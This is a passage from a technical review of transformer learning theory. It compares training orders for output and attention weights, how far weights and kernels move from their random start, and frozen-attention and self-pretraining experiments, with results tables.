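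This fits Arda and colleagues' claim that sequence length does not destabilise attention. However, the relevant value was always the second token in the input, and the tokens carried position codes, so the transformer did not have to find a relevant token whose position changed. They also do not report how far the weights moved without the projection, so the experiment doesn't show whether the weights stayed near their initial values.

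### The order of training

Han and Ghoshdastidar tested whether updating the output before the attention also works for other tasks. Besides detecting one unknown symbol, the networks had to detect either of two symbols (OR) or both of them (AND), solve the even-pairs task, and predict the next symbol from symbol pairs seen earlier in the same input (in-context pairs). Another task was regression with a single relevant token. Most tasks used an alphabet of 50 symbols, 12,500 training examples and 2,500 test examples.

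The table gives mean results over 50 random starts. The last column shows test loss, and the other columns show test accuracy. For AND, every phase that trained the attention had several steps, even where the table lists only one.

| Training plan | One symbol | OR | AND | Even pairs | In-context pairs | Regression (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at every step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
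| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| One attention step, then output | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| One output step, one attention step | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| One output step, one attention step, then output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The three-phase plan matches joint training on every task except AND, even though the theorem covers only the detection of one symbol. For one-symbol detection and in-context pairs, one output step and one attention step give perfect accuracy, so the last phase only lowers the loss.

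AND needs several heads, and Han and Ghoshdastidar used four. They suggest that with random output weights, some heads already favour a target symbol at the start, so their attention receives a useful gradient even before a training step on the output weights. Consistent with this, starting all weights at zero reduced the accuracy of the three-phase plan on AND to 0.68, because the four heads then stay identical. The training order may therefore matter less in networks with many heads.

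Training only the output reached 86% accuracy on the one-symbol task. Han and Ghoshdastidar used squared loss in this experiment, so it does not show how well output training would work with logistic loss. They used logistic loss on even pairs, where output training stayed at chance, as expected for a task that a plain average cannot solve. The three-phase plan scored perfectly on even pairs, but the training and test data were the same 2,046 strings, so the score does not demonstrate generalisation.

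During joint training on the one-symbol task, the output weights separated first. The attention began to move noticeably around step 31 and was nearly saturated by step 127. The output weights were also ahead of the attention on the other tasks, but on even pairs the lead was brief, and the attention settled first.

### How far weights and kernels move

The near-initialisation theorems describe a trained network only if its weights, or at least its tangent kernel, change little from the random start. In *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, Ding (2026) compared the starting and final weights of five Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The feedforward and attention-output matrices moved far from their starting values and changed direction, although the distribution of their weights' sizes changed little except in scale.

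By comparison, in the widest network of Arda and colleagues' teacher test, the projection limited an attention matrix's movement to at most 0.19 from a starting matrix with a norm of about 8. This limit is 2.3% of the starting norm and keeps the cosine similarity between the two matrices above 0.999.

Other measurements show large changes in the weights. *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the query, key and value weights of a GPT-2-style model spread out quickly early in training, especially in the lower layers. *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that weights deviate most from their initial distribution when they start small, and that weight decay limits their growth. All these models were trained to predict text over long runs. The weights of a classifier trained briefly on a small labelled sample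 may change less.

Direct measurements of the kernel matter more than measurements of the weights, because large weight changes do not prove that the kernel changes. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks the kernel of a vision transformer on ten training points over 800 epochs (passes through the training data). The kernel's distance from a fixed reference kernel fell sharply in the first 50 epochs and then stayed near zero. The paper presents this as evidence that the kernel stabilises quickly. But the theorems need the kernel to stay close to its value at the random start, and the early fall shows that it did not.

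*On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes the same two phases for neural networks in general, with fast kernel change at first and nearly linear training afterwards. Wu and colleagues also saw this pattern in their transformer on synthetic data. A linear analysis may therefore describe the later phase well, but only if it uses the kernel that early training produced. The theorems use the kernel of the random starting weights and do not predict how it changes in the first phase.

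Depth probably makes the early change larger. *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (2026) finds that the kernel of a convolutional network rotates more during training as depth grows relative to width. This happened even where the kernel varied little between random initializations, so a kernel that is predictable at initialization may still change during training. None of these works reports a comparable measurement for transformers of varying depth.

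Freezing the attention gives a more direct test of whether a classifier uses what its attention learns. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five tasks with long inputs. They also tried self-pretraining, in which the network first learns to fill in hidden parts of the same training inputs and then trains on the labels. The table shows the highest accuracy on held-out data.

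| Task | Random start, all weights trained | Random start, attention frozen | Self-pretraining, then all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 50% | 54% | 72% |
| PathFinder (tracing paths) | 67% | 50% | 85% |
| ListOps (nested operations) | 40% | 40% | 56% |
| Document retrieval | 78% | 78% | 88% |
| Text classification | 65% | 65% | 89% |

Training the attention from a random start did not help on four of the five tasks. This resembles the near-initialisation theorems that would still hold if the attention were frozen. Yet self-pretraining raised accuracy by 10 to 24 percentage points without additional data, so useful attention patterns existed and training on labels had not produced them.

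In one-layer models on CIFAR-10 and PathFinder, Coser and colleagues traced the gain from self-pretraining to better starting values for the query and key matrices. Self-pretraining also raised accuracy on the training data, which points to a failure of optimisation as well as generalisation. The theorems about training from random weights with only labels therefore cover a procedure that often leaves the attention almost unused on these tasks.
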